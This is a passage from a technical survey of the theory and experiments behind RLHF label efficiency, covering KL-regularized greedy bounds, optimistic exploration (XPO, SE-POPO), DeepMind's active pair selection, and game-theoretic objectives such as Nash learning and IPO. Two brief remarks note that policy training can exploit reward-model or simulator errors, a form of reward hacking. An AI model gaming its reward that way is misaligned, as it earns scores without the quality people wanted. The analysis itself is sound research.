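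Their small simulation represents each prompt and each of six fixed responses as a vector of five random numbers, and a 5 × 5 matrix determines the reward of each response to each prompt. At β = 1, they compared greedy sampling with two versions of an algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertain responses, running each five times. Regret grew at nearly the same rate for all three, but was slightly higher for greedy sampling by the end, which agrees with its larger constant in the theory. Greedy sampling also converged at β = 1/2 and β = 1/3, but they didn't test the much weaker penalties common in practice, where the theorem's constant becomes enormous.

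### How deployed training differs

Anthropic and Meta collected comparisons in weekly rounds without an uncertainty bonus more than two years before this theorem. It can help explain why their approach worked but can't have influenced it. It also shows that the lack of a bonus isn't necessarily a flaw, contrary to what most earlier theory suggested. (Some experiments with large models do find a benefit from deliberate exploration.)

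Deployed loops often draw both responses from the current model or recent versions of it, whereas Wu and colleagues draw one of the two from the reference policy. Their regret bound doesn't seem to depend on this choice. The proof could measure errors relative to the current policy's responses instead, and the remaining steps would give the same constant.

The choice can still make a practical difference. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an unlucky start leads the learner to rate A at 1 and both B and C at 0. At β = 1, the current policy still gives C about once in 20 responses. At β = 0.1, it gives C about once in 130,000, while the reference policy still gives it once in ten. Using the reference policy for one response is therefore a simple way to explore that doesn't fade as β shrinks. But once the current policy is much better than the reference policy, labelers almost always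 prefer the current policy's response, so their choices provide little information.

The theorem also assumes that the learner refits the reward after every comparison and then samples from the exact optimum, but a company that retrains a neural network every week does neither.

### How many comparisons the bound requires

We can put numbers into Theorem 4 by setting ε = 0.05, C = 1 and log(N/δ) = 10,000. A linear reward with 4,000 features has roughly this value of log(N/δ) if each weight can take a dozen values. The last column gives log N/(βε), the order of the lower bound by Heyang Zhao and colleagues, without its constant.

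| β | Comparisons sufficient under Theorem 4 | Order of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 million | 200,000 |
| 0.5 | 360 million | 400,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2 million |

From the first row to the last, the lower bound increases tenfold and the sufficient number of comparisons increases about 660 million times. Meta collected about 1.4 million new comparisons for Llama 2. If the reward model were a network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, log N would be about 8 × 10¹⁰, and even the first row would rise to 2 × 10¹⁴.

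Theorem 4 gives a sufficient number of comparisons, and that number is too high, so none of these figures is an estimate of how many labels a developer needs. With rewards between 0 and 1, the unchanged reference policy is always within 1/(8β) of the best policy. At β = 2.5 this bound is 0.05, so the reference policy meets the target with no comparisons, while the formula gives 2.9 million. At β = 1 the reference policy is within 0.125, and the 24 million comparisons only guarantee reducing that gap to 0.05.

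Part of the excess comes from the proof. When Wu and colleagues switch to the reference policy, only one of the two responses changes its distribution, so a factor of exp(1/β) appears to be enough where they use exp(2/β). This change alone would lower the last row to about 7 × 10¹¹. The ratio limit is also a worst case. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the best policy gives C 6.6 times as often as the reference policy does, while the limit for rewards between 0 and 2 is 55.

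Dividing all the rewards and β by the same number leaves the policy unchanged, so the theorem's β is the KL coefficient divided by the range of the rewards. With a coefficient of 0.1 and rewards that range over 5 units, β is 0.02, and the formula gives more than 10⁵¹ comparisons. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response wins more than 73% of its comparisons. A wider range makes the reward harder to estimate, as in the bounds for fitted rewards.

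A developer can use the formula to see how the requirement changes. It is proportional to the complexity of the reward class and to the mismatch between the data and the reference policy, and it doubles when ε is halved. The dependence on β is less informative because it differs so much between the upper and lower bounds.

### Is the exponential factor necessary?

Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy sampling needs a factor like exp(2/β), which optimistic methods don't have. According to Ji and colleagues' summary, the 2025 optimistic algorithm has regret of order (1/β) · d · log N · log T.

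In September 2026, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension from the greedy bound but not the exponential. For a learner that sees numerical rewards, their regret bound is of order

(1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ),

and they extend the analysis to comparisons. Their proof uses the ratio limit in a new way. Any two policies that the learner has used differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β) in the probability they give a response. Data from every earlier round are therefore informative about the current policy, up to that factor, and the average squared error in round t is at most about exp(2/β)/t. There is no need to count how many surprises the reward class allows.

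If we ignore constants and small differences in the logarithms, the greedy bound is better than the optimistic one when exp(2/β) is less than d. This requires β above 0.29 for d = 1,000 and above 0.14 for d = 1 million. At β = 0.02, d would have to exceed 10⁴³. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which greedy sampling has the stronger guarantee when regularization is strong, and optimism has it when regularization is weak. But both are upper bounds, so a worse one for greedy sampling doesn't prove that it performs worse.

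*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exponential can disappear when the available responses are varied enough for the learner to measure every feature. It proves a greedy regret bound proportional to 1/β, times d⁴ and the square of log T, where d is now the number of features. The proof assumes that the features of the available responses extend in every direction, and the bound gets worse if some direction is barely represented. With 1,000 features, d⁴ is already 10¹², so the bound is no more usable for calculating label budgets.

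Lee and colleagues also show that their quadratic bound holds for any strongly convex regularizer (roughly, one whose penalty curves upward at least as fast as a quadratic), not just the KL divergence. One example is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. Earlier proofs relied on the closed-form solution, which is specific to KL.

### When the fast rate begins

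Once constants are included, a logarithmic regret bound is better than a square-root bound only when the sample is large enough. Ji and colleagues found the threshold for the simplest case, a bandit with K options, no prompts and numerical rewards. Their optimistic algorithm adds to each option's average reward a bonus that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of times that option has been tried. If T is larger than K/β², its regret is of order (K/β) · log² T, and no algorithm can improve on (K/β) · log T. If T is smaller, the regret is of order √(KT) up to logarithmic factors, as it would be without a penalty, and no algorithm can do much better.

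With ten options and β = 0.1, the fast rate therefore begins after about 1,000 rounds. Lowering β to 0.02 raises this to 25,000 rounds, and increasing the options to 1,000 at that β raises it to 2.5 million. A language model has far more than 1,000 possible responses, so the formula is meaningful for it only if similarities between responses reduce the problem to a manageable number of features.

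Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, finds the same kind of change in problems with many steps. For K combinations of state and action and an effective horizon of H steps, the necessary and sufficient number of samples is, up to logarithms and for small enough ε, about

K · H³ / ( ε · max(ε, β) ).

When ε is larger than β, this is the usual 1/ε² rate. When ε is smaller, the requirement is lower by a factor of β/ε. At ε = 0.05, the penalty reduces the requirement by a factor of 20 when β = 1 and a factor of 2 when β = 0.1, and has no effect when β = 0.02. Simulations on a small problem with H = 40 showed the expected change from one rate to the other.

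Liu assumes that the learner knows the rewards and must learn how actions change the state. RLHF is the reverse, since the effect of adding a word to a text is known but the reward is not. The formula is therefore only a guide to RLHF, but its dependence on ε and β agrees with the results for bandits, where the rewards are unknown.

The benefit of the fast rate also depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants the penalized policy itself can use a moderate β and benefit from the fast rate. But if the penalty is only a means of finding a high-reward policy, β has to be small enough not to distort the result. Liu calculates that this requires β to be smaller than ε, which brings back the 1/ε² rate. Ji and colleagues also warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on the penalized objective may not have the best possible regret when measured by reward alone.

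### Wrong models and noisy labels

All these theorems assume realizability, meaning that the learner's class of reward functions contains the true one. If the best function in the class is instead off by as much as 0.1 on some responses, then by the quadratic bound a policy based on it may fall short by up to 0.1²/(2β), which is 0.005 at β = 1, 0.05 at β = 0.1 and 0.25 at β = 0.02. A strong penalty therefore limits the loss from a wrong model as well as from a noisy estimate. More comparisons don't reduce the loss from a wrong model, so regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

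*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a regret guarantee with an explicit term for the model's error. The benchmark is still the best policy for the true reward, even though the learner can't represent that reward. However, the algorithm adds optimistic bonuses, so it isn't greedy. The size of these bonuses depends on the model's largest error over all prompts and responses, which the learner must know in advance. A developer doesn't know this number, and it may be large for a neural reward model, because reinforcement learning is good at finding the responses that the model misjudges most. The learner also sees numerical rewards, so the result covers only part of the RLHF problem.

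Random errors in the labels are less serious. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, study labels deliberately flipped with a known probability to protect labelers' privacy. Their algorithms keep the fast rates, using pessimism offline and optimism online, and they prove that the offline rate is the best possible. Flipping multiplies the effective number of comparisons by (1 − 2p)², where p is the flipping probability. At 25%, the proportion that Coste and colleagues used to imitate disagreement, a developer would need four times as many comparisons. This works because the learner includes the known probability in its likelihood, but real labelers make mistakes at an unknown rate that varies with the difficulty of the pair.

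### Training with little or no penalty

The papers on fast rates motivate their objective by its use in language-model training, but developers have often set the KL coefficient very low. OpenAI used 0.02 for InstructGPT. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used 0.001 and remarked that the penalty might be unnecessary. The Anthropic policies still stayed within a moderate divergence of the initial model, but mainly because training stopped rather than because the penalty balanced the reward.

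Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answer, has moved further in this direction. DeepSeek used a KL coefficient of 0.001 when it trained its reasoning model R1 this way. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the penalty in *DAPO*, a widely copied training recipe, arguing that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Mistral removed it for its Magistral models the same year, partly to save the compute needed to run a copy of the reference model.

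These runs get their reward from a checker rather than from people's comparisons, so they are not RLHF in the theorems' sense. A checker is also harder to exploit than a learned reward, which removes the main reason for the penalty. Developers have kept the penalty more often when training on preferences. Meta, for example, used DPO with β = 0.1 for Llama 3. But the effective penalty weakens when developers update the reference policy after each round, as Tran and colleagues did. Three such rounds at β = 1 amount to β = 1/3, which raises the number of comparisons in the worked example from 24 million to about 4 billion.

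If β is zero, the fast rates and the ratio limit no longer hold, and greedy sampling loses its guarantee. PPO's clipping doesn't replace the penalty, because it limits how far the policy moves in each update but not how far it can move over many updates. An entropy bonus could restore the fast rate under the conditions of Lee and colleagues. A KL coefficient of 0.001 helps only on very long runs. Under Ji and colleagues' formula, a bandit with ten options and rewards between 0 and 1 would need about 10 million rounds before the logarithmic bound applied.

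## Choosing informative comparisons

When the KL penalty is weak, a learner that follows its current reward estimate may never generate the responses that would be most useful to learn from. Developers can look for such responses by adding an optimism bonus to the training loss, which moves the policy toward responses whose reward is uncertain. Alternatively, they can have the policy generate many responses to each prompt and send labelers the two whose comparison would be most informative.

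### A bonus in the loss

Passive exploration means collecting comparisons of whatever the current policy generates. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that it can fail for a very long time. With two possible responses, a β below 0.087 and some reference policy, there is a fixed chance that every policy online DPO produces in the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best policy by at least 1/8. That period is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01.

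To see why, suppose the usual response has a reward of 1 less than a better one, with rewards of 0 and 1, and the reference policy gives the better one only once in 22,000 samples. At β = 0.05, the best policy gives the better response almost always and scores 0.5, while the reference policy scores about 0. A learner that has never sampled the better response, and assigns it no higher reward than the usual one, keeps sampling like the reference policy, so it needs about 11,000 comparisons on average before the better response appears. An optimistic learner assigns the better response a reward of 1 until labelers show otherwise, so it tries that response immediately.

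The method of Xie and colleagues, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), adds one term to the DPO loss. They derive it token by token, but for whole responses it follows from the closed form. Let an optimistic learner choose the reward function r that minimizes

L(r) − λ · ( β log Z − average of r under π₀ ),

where L(r) is the usual loss on the comparisons and λ sets the strength of the optimism. The quantity β log Z is the best possible score on the penalized objective if r is the true reward. Among reward functions that fit the labelers' choices about equally well, the learner therefore favours the one that promises the most. (The formula subtracts the average under the reference policy because comparisons determine only differences in reward.) Writing r as β log(π/π₀) + β log Z removes Z and leaves −β times the average of log(π/π₀) in the brackets. Since π₀ is fixed, the learner minimizes

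DPO loss + α · ( sum of log π(ỹ|x) over responses ỹ drawn from the reference policy ),

where α absorbs λ and β. The pessimistic adversary of Liu and colleagues minimizes the same bracket instead of maximizing it, so their likelihood term has the opposite sign. It raises the probability of the baseline's responses, and XPO's term lowers it.

In the earlier case, labelers have compared A with B but never seen C. The DPO loss is equally low whether C gets 0%, 34% or 90% of the probability. If the reference policy's samples so far were all A or B, the bonus favours 90%, because it rewards taking probability from A and B, and C is the only other response. The policy then generates C, and if labelers dislike it, their choices raise the DPO loss of any policy that favours it.

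Xie and colleagues' proof splits a policy's shortfall into two parts. Write e for the policy's implicit reward minus the true reward. Then

J(π⋆) − J(π) = β · ( average of log π − log π⋆ under π₀ ) + ( average of e under π ) − ( average of e under π₀ ).

The bonus keeps the first part small. The other two terms compare errors on the current policy's responses with errors on the reference policy's, which is why XPO draws one response of each pair from each policy. With T comparisons, one of the policies it produces falls short by at most about

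(V + R) · exp(2R) · √( C · log N / T ),

up to a constant and logarithms of T. Here R is the range of the rewards, N is the number of policies in the class, and V limits how far the implicit rewards can be from zero. The coefficient C measures how well the best possible data distribution would cover every policy in the class. In the two-response problem it is at most 2, however rarely the reference policy gives the better response. The bound has no explicit factor of exp(1/β).

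The guarantee requires the class to contain π⋆ and the learner to minimize the loss exactly at each step. The bonus makes the loss non-convex, which shifts part of the difficulty of exploration to optimization. Xie and colleagues expect the minimization to become harder as β shrinks.

### Lopsided comparisons

The factor exp(2R) remains, and the number of comparisons needed grows with its square, so a reward range of 5 multiplies the requirement by exp(20), or about 500 million. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a factor isn't intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, although Xie and colleagues had considered it so.

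They trace the factor to comparisons with a much weaker response. Suppose the current policy's response has a reward of 5, the best one has 6, and the reference policy's has 0. Against the reference response, the current one wins 99.3% of the time and the best one 99.8%. Against a response with a reward of 5, the two would win 50% and 73% of the time. Telling the two apart takes about 60 times as many comparisons with the reference response as with the response of reward 5.

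The SE-POPO algorithm therefore changes what the policy is compared against. In each stage of training, one response comes from the policy being trained and the other from a fixed sampler. The first sampler is the reference policy, and each later one is the policy that the previous stage produced. Each stage improves the sampler's reward by at least a constant amount, so about R stages bring it close to the best policy. By then most comparisons are nearly even, so a small error in predicted win rates means a small error in reward. SE-POPO also bases the bonus on the win rate that a reward function predicts against the sampler, instead of the best score it predicts.

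The resulting guarantee needs about d · R⁷ · log N / ε² comparisons, where d is the number of features and N the number of candidate reward functions.

| Reward range R | Factor exp(4R) in XPO's requirement | Factor R⁷ in SE-POPO's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 1 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 128 |
| 5 | 490 million | 78,000 |
| 10 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 10 million |

The improvement matters most where one answer is plainly right, the case Chen and colleagues have in mind. OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so they were mostly judging closer pairs. The main theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in fixed features, which is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry curve, although an appendix extends the result to more general classes. The theorem also takes β close to zero and measures only the shortfall in reward, so it applies where the fast rates of the previous section don't help.

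The two papers disagree about where the second response should come from. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop exploration when β is small. Chen and colleagues warn that a reference response loses too predictably to be informative. Both warnings can be right, because the first is about finding new responses and the second is about ranking those already found. In an experiment with plain iterative DPO, Chen and colleagues found little difference in win rate over the starting model after two rounds (87.0% with both responses from the current policy, 86.8% with one from the reference policy). After three rounds the rates were 91.2% and 89.4%. They also report that the average reward kept rising with the first method but changed little with the second. (Their table prints the two third-round rewards the other way round, which contradicts their text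 and their main results.)

### How much the bonus gained

Xie and colleagues tested XPO with Dong and colleagues' published pipeline, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a preference model in place of labelers. After three rounds, XPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 27.3% for the same pipeline without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, XPO scored 27.2, compared with 24.9 without the bonus. XPO was slightly behind on both benchmarks after the first round. Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can change these win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than either final difference.

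Chen and colleagues compared all three methods in a similar setup with a different preference model:

| Method, after three rounds | Win rate on held-out prompts, same judge as in training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 36.1% | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2% | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1% | 8.39 |

Chen and colleagues argue that the first column is closest to real use, because the same people would provide feedback during training and judge the result afterwards. That column also has the smallest gains, at most 1 point. Both bonuses made responses about 4% longer than plain DPO did, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the bonus itself.

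These experiments use a simpler version of SE-POPO than the one first derived. It omits the part of the bonus that requires fresh responses from the current policy, because generating them was too slow. The remaining part lowers the probability of the sampler's responses, much as XPO's bonus does. Essentially the same guarantee provably holds after this change if β is small enough. But three large rounds of training can't test a theorem about how shortfalls shrink over many rounds.

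### Picking the pair to label

Google DeepMind's researchers have worked mainly on the other approach. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had the Gemini Nano language model generate 100 responses to each prompt. An algorithm chose two of them, and a simulated rater, built on the larger Gemini Pro, picked the better one. The reward model was a small network that took Gemini Nano's internal representation of the text as input. To measure uncertainty, the researchers trained ten such networks and compared how much their predictions differed.

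They compared several rules for choosing the pair:

- **Passive exploration** takes two responses at random.
- **Boltzmann exploration** favours responses with a high estimated reward and ignores uncertainty.
- **Infomax** takes the pair on which the ten networks' predicted preferences vary most.
- **Double Thompson sampling** picks one of the ten networks at random and takes its favourite response, then repeats this until it has a different second response.

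Double Thompson sampling did best. It matched the quality that passive exploration reached with 30,000 comparisons while using about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it wasted comparisons on determining exactly how bad some poor responses were.

The language model stayed fixed in this study. At test time it generated 100 responses and returned the one that the reward model scored highest. This setup puts passive exploration at a disadvantage, because the reward model has to rank the best of 100 responses but learns from comparisons of ordinary ones. Part of the tenfold saving may therefore come from comparing better responses rather than from measuring uncertainty.

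Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, removed this limitation by training the policy as well. They used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts on varied subjects, including writing, coding and mathematics. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The current policy generates 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs per prompt, 100 ensemble members each predict the probability that a rater will prefer the first response. The rater sees the pair with the greatest variance in these predictions.
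3. The 64 choices update the reward model and the ensemble.
4. The policy trains on pairs from these prompts, and on pairs from 64 new prompts that only the reward model judges.

The variance distinguishes disagreement among ensemble members from uncertainty they share. If every member predicts a 50% chance, the variance is zero, and a rater's choice would be close to a coin toss. If half the members predict 20% and half predict 80%, the variance is 0.09, and the rater's choice will show which half is closer to the truth. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

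Each ensemble member adds two small networks to the shared reward estimate. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on the raters' choices. Where there are many comparisons, the trained network learns to cancel the random one, but elsewhere the random part remains and the members' estimates differ. The members are therefore less likely to share errors, which was a weakness of the ensembles in Coste and colleagues' experiments. The added networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

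The selection rule is infomax, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. One plausible reason it did better this time is that the 16 responses now come from a policy that keeps improving, so fewer comparisons are wasted on poor responses.

### The tenfold gain and its parts

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the algorithm matched the win rate over the starting model that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. But the two procedures differ in more than how they choose pairs. Asghari and colleagues tested two intermediate versions:

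| Version | Where the compared responses come from | How the pair is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model throughout | At random |
| Periodic | Latest policy, retrained from the start every 25,600 choices | At random |
| Online | Current policy, updated after every 64 choices | At random from 16 |
| Information-directed | Current policy, updated after every 64 choices | Greatest variance among 16 |

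The difference between the first and third rows shows the effect of online updating, and the difference between the last two rows shows the effect of the choice of pair. Asghari and colleagues report that all three alternatives do much better than offline training and that information-directed exploration does best. They plot the results as curves but do not give a separate multiple for each effect. The tenfold figure therefore describes the whole system, and exploration alone accounts for less.

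The saving also depends on the baseline. The weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta resembled the periodic version more than the offline one, so the saving for a company that works this way would be smaller than tenfold.

At first, the policy's performance collapsed after some number of batches of online updates. Stopping earlier or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave a worse final policy. Asghari and colleagues solved the problem with what they call an affirmative nudge. Their update raises or lowers a response's log-probability in proportion to its predicted chance of winning the comparison, minus one half. The nudge adds a small positive constant to that difference, so a response with an even chance becomes slightly more likely.

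In standard policy-gradient theory, such a constant has no effect on average if the responses are an unselected sample from the policy. Here the responses are selected, because the policy samples only from its five most likely tokens at each step and many training pairs consist of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The nudge may work like the likelihood term that developers add to DPO, which also stops the probability of good responses from falling. The evidence for the nudge is experimental, and Asghari and colleagues say they developed all four versions through trial and error.

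They also tried updating the policy without a separate reward model, as XPO and SE-POPO do. The best version of this improved somewhat on offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online algorithm. This fits earlier findings that training a separate reward model makes better use of new responses, and it suggests that adding a bonus to DPO may not be the best way to explore.

### How far the result extends

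A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the raters. It scored each response, then picked the preferred one at random with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Real labelers' choices are less regular than the simulator's. The same simulator also determined the final win rates, so the experiment can't show whether the policy learned to exploit errors in the simulator that people would notice.

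The paper's largest gain, a factor of 1,000, is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fit a curve of the form 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b) to each method's win rates after n choices. By these curves, a million choices with exploration would match a billion with offline RLHF. A billion choices is 5,000 times the size of the training set. For the gain to grow from 10 to 1,000, the exponent b for exploration has to be about 2.2 times the exponent for offline RLHF. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million choices would be about 230. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising toward 100%. In the 2024 study, every method's curve appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of the reward model.

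Other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly because the prompts are internal to Google, and Asghari and colleagues write that their intention is "not to provide sufficient detail to reproduce our results". The algorithm needs fewer labels but more computation, since it generates 2,048 responses for every 64 choices, or 32 per label.

### Fast rates and large constants

A tenfold saving in labels is compatible with the proof by Wu and colleagues that greedy sampling is efficient. The proof concerns how regret grows with the number of rounds T, and two methods can both have regret of order log T when one needs ten times as many labels as the other. Theorists can set aside the factor of ten as a constant, but it could have made a difference of more than a million labels in Meta's work on Llama 2.

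In the two-response example, a greedy learner loses about 0.5 per round for an average of 11,000 rounds before it finds the better response, and little after that. Its regret still grows like log T in the long run. The example suggests that some factor exponential in 1/β, like the one in the greedy bounds, is unavoidable when the reference policy rarely gives the best response, even if one response in each pair comes from the reference policy.

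The bounds show the same trade-off. XPO's bound on the shortfall shrinks more slowly than the greedy bound, at a rate of 1/√T, but has no factor of exp(2/β). Consider the two-response problem with rewards between 0 and 1 and V = 1, ignoring logarithms and unspecified constants. At β = 1, the greedy bound is better for any accuracy a developer could want. At β = 0.05, exp(2/β) is about 2 × 10¹⁷, so XPO's bound is better. The faster rate therefore doesn't reliably indicate which bound requires fewer labels.

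DeepMind's algorithm reduces a different constant. It chooses among 16 responses that the policy has already generated, so it can't compare a response that the policy didn't sample. In the example, the better response would appear among 16 samples about once in 1,400 prompts, compared with once in 11,000 for two samples. Selection mainly helps by making better use of labels on responses that the policy can already produce.

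The theorem also doesn't describe DeepMind's training. The KL penalty there pulls the policy toward a running average of its own recent parameters instead of a fixed reference policy. The policy can therefore keep drifting as long as that raises the reward, and the limit on probability ratios used in the greedy proof doesn't apply. The theory doesn't predict the projected growth of the gain either. Wu and colleagues prove rates of the same order for offline and online learning when the data cover the reference policy's responses, so the ratio between the two could settle at a constant.

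Theory supports active selection in simpler settings. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bounds the number of labels needed based on the particular problem instead of the worst case. It also offers a simpler greedy rule for practical use.

### Independent tests

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) provides the closest independent support. Its algorithm chooses which prompts to send to the judge. The policy generates 20 responses to each prompt, and each member of an ensemble votes for the best one. If the votes are divided, the judge compares two responses; if they mostly agree, the ensemble's prediction serves as the label. The ensemble is trained only on the judge's labels, not on its own predictions.

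A reward model again replaced human judges. With equal numbers of its labels, up to about 30,000, AERO had higher win rates than online DPO on models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. It also beat a method with an optimism bonus and, by a smaller margin, the method of *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), which combines Thompson sampling with choosing the most uncertain comparison. A test with 8 billion parameters used only one random seed. AERO's policy also trains on extra pairs labeled by its ensemble, so its advantage doesn't come only from choosing better comparisons for the judge to label.

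*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared random and active selection in online DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with judges ranging from a small classifier to GPT-5. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and it made each cycle take about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained for harmlessness, where some runs with random selection lost much of their accuracy on standard benchmarks and runs with active selection did not.

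Their rule picks the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. In these pairs, the model already scores one response well above the other, whereas DeepMind's rule looks for pairs on which an ensemble's predictions differ. The result is good evidence against assuming that every active rule beats random choice, but it doesn't test the rule that produced the tenfold gain.

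*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tests rules from the bandit literature for building a preference data set for later training. Several did worse than random selection, including double Thompson sampling, which won in DeepMind's first study. Such rules often pair two strong answers, which helps a learner find the best response but gives weak guidance to a model trained on the finished data set. Rules that paired a strong answer with a clearly weaker one did better. A rule's value therefore depends on whether the labels guide a policy that is still generating responses or go into a fixed data set.

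None of these studies reran DeepMind's 2026 algorithm, so none independently replicates its main result. Asghari and colleagues don't name any released model trained with it. Their prompts came from a collection that Google routinely uses for post-training, so the research is close to production, but this doesn't show that Google has adopted the method.

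## Training objectives derived from game theory and mirror descent

Most of the methods described so far assume that people choose between responses according to an underlying reward. In late 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published two papers that drop this assumption. Two of the researchers later helped develop a training method at Cohere, which used it for a released model. One of the 2023 papers also relies on mirror descent, a procedure from 1983 that Apple and Moonshot AI have used in their training.

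### Preferences that no reward can represent

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) argues against reward models with an example in which labelers' combined preferences are circular, although no single labeler's are. A third of labelers prefer A to B, a third prefer B to C, and a third prefer C to A. Each labeler is indifferent between the two options in every other pair and picks at random. Overall, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three.

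If labelers prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time, no Bradley–Terry reward can match their preferences, because the model requires the preferred response in each pair to have the higher reward. When labelers compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the three responses the same reward and predicts even odds for every pair. When they compare only A with B and B with C, the fit puts A's reward 1.39 above C's and predicts that A beats C 80% of the time. A fitted reward can therefore depend on which pairs the data contain, even with unlimited labels.

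Bradley–Terry can also fail without a cycle. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 88% of the time. If the population instead prefers A to C only 75% of the time, it has a clear ranking, but no Bradley–Terry reward reproduces its choices. It is uncertain how often real preferences are circular, and Munos and colleagues describe this as a long-standing research question. Disagreement doesn't by itself create a cycle, though it is common. Apple (2025) found that its graders differed on about 20–30% of a sample of comparisons.

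The alternative is a preference model, which takes both responses as input and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. It has no score to maximize, so training needs a different goal. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that a response from policy π beats one from a rival π′. Munos and colleagues look for the policy

π⋆ = the π that maximizes the smallest value of P(π ≻ π′) over all rivals π′.

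This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy. The game is symmetric, so the smallest value is exactly one half, and no rival beats π⋆ more than half the time on average. In the example, π⋆ answers A, B and C a third of the time each. A policy that always answers A would lose to one that always answers C.

Munos and colleagues then slightly shrink the group that prefers C to A, to 31.3% of the labelers, with 34.3% in each of the other groups. A now gets the highest fitted reward by a small margin. A policy that maximizes only this reward always answers A, although labelers still prefer C to A 66% of the time. The equilibrium barely changes, to 34% A, 31% B and 34% C.

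This comparison leaves out the KL penalty. The fitted rewards differ by only about 0.02 from one response to the next, so with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, RLHF would also give A 34% of the time. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that would rise to 67%. In this example, the two goals lead to clearly different policies only when the penalty is weak.

### A finite target for each comparison

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, keep the penalty and change how training values a win. Their general objective is

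average of Ψ( P(y ≻ y′) ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y comes from the policy in training, y′ comes from the policy μ that generated the data, and Ψ is an increasing function. If Ψ(q) = log( q/(1−q) ), the log-odds of winning, and Bradley–Terry holds, the solution is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, as does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. If one response wins all its comparisons with another, the fitted difference in reward is infinite, and the best policy under DPO never gives the losing response, whatever the value of β. This can easily happen by chance, since a response that people prefer 80% of the time wins three comparisons out of three about half the time. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF with a separate reward model has less of this problem because developers regularize the reward model, which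 keeps its scores finite.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets Ψ(q) = q. The reward of a response is then its win rate against μ, which lies between 0 and 1. With the implicit reward h(x, y) = β log( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) from DPO, the best policy satisfies

h(x, y) − h(x, y′) = P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ).

The data contain the results of single comparisons, not win rates against μ. Azar and colleagues prove that a squared-error loss has the same minimizer if the result of the comparison, 1 or 0, replaces the right-hand side. This works because the left-hand side is a difference of one term for each response, so the effect of the particular opponent averages out. Each comparison enters the loss in both orders, once with result 1 and once with result 0. Up to constants, the two squared errors add up to

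( h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂) − ½ )²,

where y₁ is the preferred response. Training therefore widens the gap in implicit reward to ½ and no further, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Take two responses with an even reference policy, and suppose people always prefer the first. IPO gives the first response 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1. DPO gives it 100% of the time at both.

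The accompanying theorem assumes unlimited data and doesn't bound the number of comparisons needed. If μ and the reference policy give positive probability to the same responses, the IPO loss has exactly one minimum among policies that give positive probability to those same responses, and training can't get stuck in a local minimum. Azar and colleagues show that if the data omit a response, the loss has infinitely many minimizers, so IPO doesn't solve DPO's coverage problem. They tested IPO only on problems with two to four options and left language models to future work.

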